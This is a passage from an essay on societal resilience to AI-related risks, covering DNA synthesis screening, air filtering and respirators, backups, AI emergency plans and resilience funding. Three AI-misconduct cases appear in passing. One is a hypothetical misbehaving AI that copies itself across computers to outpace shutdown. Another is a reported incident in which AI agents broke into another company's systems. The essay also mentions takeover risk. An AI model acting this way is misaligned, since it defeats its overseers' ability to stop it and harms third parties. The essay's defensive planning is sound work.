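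The rules don't cover laboratories, companies or individuals without federal funding. Suppliers that serve only those customers can save money by not screening, and a terrorist needs to find just one of them. Screening the last tenth of the market could therefore prevent more harm than screening the first nine-tenths did. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close the gap, and major American suppliers support legislation for the whole market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might also adopt screening, even without a treaty, to keep access to American customers.

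### Physical barriers against pandemics

Masks and clean air can still slow the spread of a dangerous pathogen that gets past the screeners. They work even when no one has identified the pathogen, because a filter catches particles whether they carry measles or an engineered virus. They don't protect against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

In the standard Wells–Riley model of airborne infection, the chance that a person in a room becomes infected is:

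Chance of infection = 1 − *e*⁻ᵈ

In this formula, *e* is a constant, about 2.718, and *d* is the dose of infectious particles the person breathes in. Four times as much clean air, from ventilation or filters, cuts the dose to a quarter. In an office where *d* is 0.5, that lowers the chance of infection from 39% to 12%. In a crowded ward where *d* is 3, the chance falls from 95% but is still 53%. Staff there also need respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter the air. A respirator that lets through 5% of particles would lower the chance in the ward to 14% even without cleaner air, provided it doesn't leak around the edges.

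A measure's effect on a whole epidemic can be quite different from its effect in one room. Suppose each infected person infects three others at the start of an outbreak. In a simple model where everyone mixes at random, 94% of people eventually catch the disease.

| Measures | New infections per case at the start | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 94% |
| Clean air that cuts transmission by 40% | 1.8 | 73% |
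| Protective equipment that cuts transmission by 45% | 1.65 | About 67% |
| Both | 0.99 | Close to zero |

Clean air or masks alone would leave most people infected, but together they stop the outbreak, as long as people keep both up until the disease has gone. A foundation that tested them separately might therefore reject both. Near the point where each case infects fewer than one other person, a second measure can prevent more infections than the first, so the rule that measures are partial substitutes fails there.

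A country can stockpile protective equipment much sooner than it can refit its buildings. If reusable respirators cost £30 each, a stockpile for 10 million essential workers would cost £300 million, plus filters and storage. These numbers are illustrative too, but buying respirators first seems sensible. They would keep food, water and hospitals going in the first months, and builders could add cleaner air to schools and offices over the following years, which would also reduce ordinary flu there.

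### Software, backups and emergency plans

Software hardening ranges from fixing known flaws to writing mathematical proofs that rule out whole classes of them. It can be very cheap where many organisations share the same code, since one fix to PHP can protect millions of websites, but it is expensive where each hospital has its own old machines. Fixes already lag far behind the discovery of flaws, so additional funding should often go to people who can write and install them.

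Backups are useful when repairs come too late. A hospital with offline copies of its records can restore them without knowing whether criminals, a careless employee or a misaligned AI damaged the originals. But the backup has to cover everything the service depends on. Bengio and colleagues recall that airports in New York reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital that backs up its records also needs a backup of the software that reads them.

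An emergency plan for AI incidents would establish who can disconnect an AI system, how essential services would run without it, and whom to inform. The main benefit is a faster response. Suppose a misbehaving system copies itself to new computers and the number of copies doubles every hour. Officials would have to deal with eight copies if they took three hours to agree on a shutdown, and 1,024 if they took ten. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

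Such plans require so few resources that most organisations should have one, even if they are unlikely to use it. But they can hardly replace the other measures on the list, because a plan to disconnect an AI system works only if people have noticed the problem, the switch still works, and the hospital can manage without the system for a while.

### Where the money is going

Wojciech Zaremba announced a new source of funding for this work in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026. Zaremba co-founded OpenAI and heads the AI resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit parent. The programme was then finalising more than $130 million in grants. The Foundation expected to spend over $1 billion on several programmes in the following year, and $25 billion in the longer term on AI resilience and medical research together.

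The $25 billion pledge therefore has to cover research on diseases such as Alzheimer's as well as resilience. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Its plans include protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. But work on model safety reduces the hazard, so not all of the $130 million can count as spending on vulnerability.

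Other funding is more clearly aimed at reducing vulnerability. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to help operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, starting in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Britain is putting £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits and access to their models instead of cash. Credits can help researchers design vaccines, but they can't be used to buy masks.

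On the hazard side, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has given $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, expects much more philanthropic money if the big AI companies list their shares. These examples don't show whether reducing hazard or reducing vulnerability gets more money, because they leave out what developers spend on their own safeguards and what governments spend on hospitals and power grids.

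Bengio and colleagues observe that known spending on resilience is small compared with investment in AI. They cite the $500 billion pledged over four years to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project, nearly 4,000 times the Foundation's $130 million. That ratio doesn't show how much good another million dollars for resilience would do. Their point about incentives is more useful. Resilience, like developers' spending on safety, mostly benefits people who don't pay for it, so it will probably need public money or liability rules.

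### Whether resilience gives companies a licence to race

Much of this money comes from OpenAI, which is also building the hazard. In March 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a "resilience-style approach" to safety was critical, according to Business Today (2026). Zaremba told the journalist Alex Heath that "there is no way to align fire" and that people have to be resilient to what AI does. In *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, Heath (2026) takes the word "resilience" to imply that AI's advance is inevitable and that society must withstand it.

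Critics can reasonably worry that a government with a good stockpile of masks will let companies release more dangerous models, much as people build houses behind a new levee. If society halves its vulnerability and the hazard then doubles, expected harm stays the same. A 25% rise in the hazard would cancel a 20% cut in vulnerability.

The worry is greater when the measures protect against one risk and the race increases another. In the pandemic and takeover example, halving pandemic deaths saved 50,000 expected lives. If the same spending encouraged developers to hurry, and this raised the probability of a takeover by just 0.125% of its starting value, the benefit would disappear. If the measures also made a takeover 2% less likely, hurrying would have to raise its probability by more than 2.125% of the starting value to do net harm.

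Nobody has a good estimate of this effect. The sums involved are tiny compared with the investment in AI, so they are unlikely to change developers' budgets directly. But a company may need permission more than money, and a promise of better cyberdefence could persuade a legislator to drop a safety requirement even if the defence is never delivered.

Zaremba's comparison with fire and electricity doesn't help the case for resilience much. His essay lists insulated wires and circuit breakers among the things that made electricity safe, but engineers built those into the technology. They are closer to safeguards on a model than to a hospital's backup generator. The essay also calls alignment critical and includes it in the programme, so Zaremba isn't proposing to give it up.

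A stronger reply is that refusing to prepare wouldn't reliably slow developers down. Dangerous capabilities get cheaper and spread, and a hospital can't stop a developer on another continent by going without backups. If the hazard keeps growing, leaving people unprotected adds to the deaths. This reply is less convincing for the most advanced models, which only a few companies can build and which governments could still restrict.

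The objection also applies to much of the work on reducing the hazard. Safeguards and alignment make models easier to sell, as Nielsen complains, and a good score on a safety test can reassure a regulator as much as a stockpile of masks can. Someone who worries that protective measures will encourage developers to race therefore has a reason to prefer binding limits on development, but not a general reason to prefer safeguards to backups.

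Some resilience measures carry a greater danger than others of justifying the development of more capable AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how vetted developers and government partners can use the company's biology model for defensive work. This may well produce better vaccines, but a defence that relies on the next AI model is also a reason to build it. Air filters and paper procedures provide no such reason, and they would still be useful if AI progress stopped.

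When deciding whether to allow a model's release, regulators could also disregard planned defences until someone has built and tested them. A developer could then cite hospitals that had restored their records in a drill, but not a grant that might fund such a drill.
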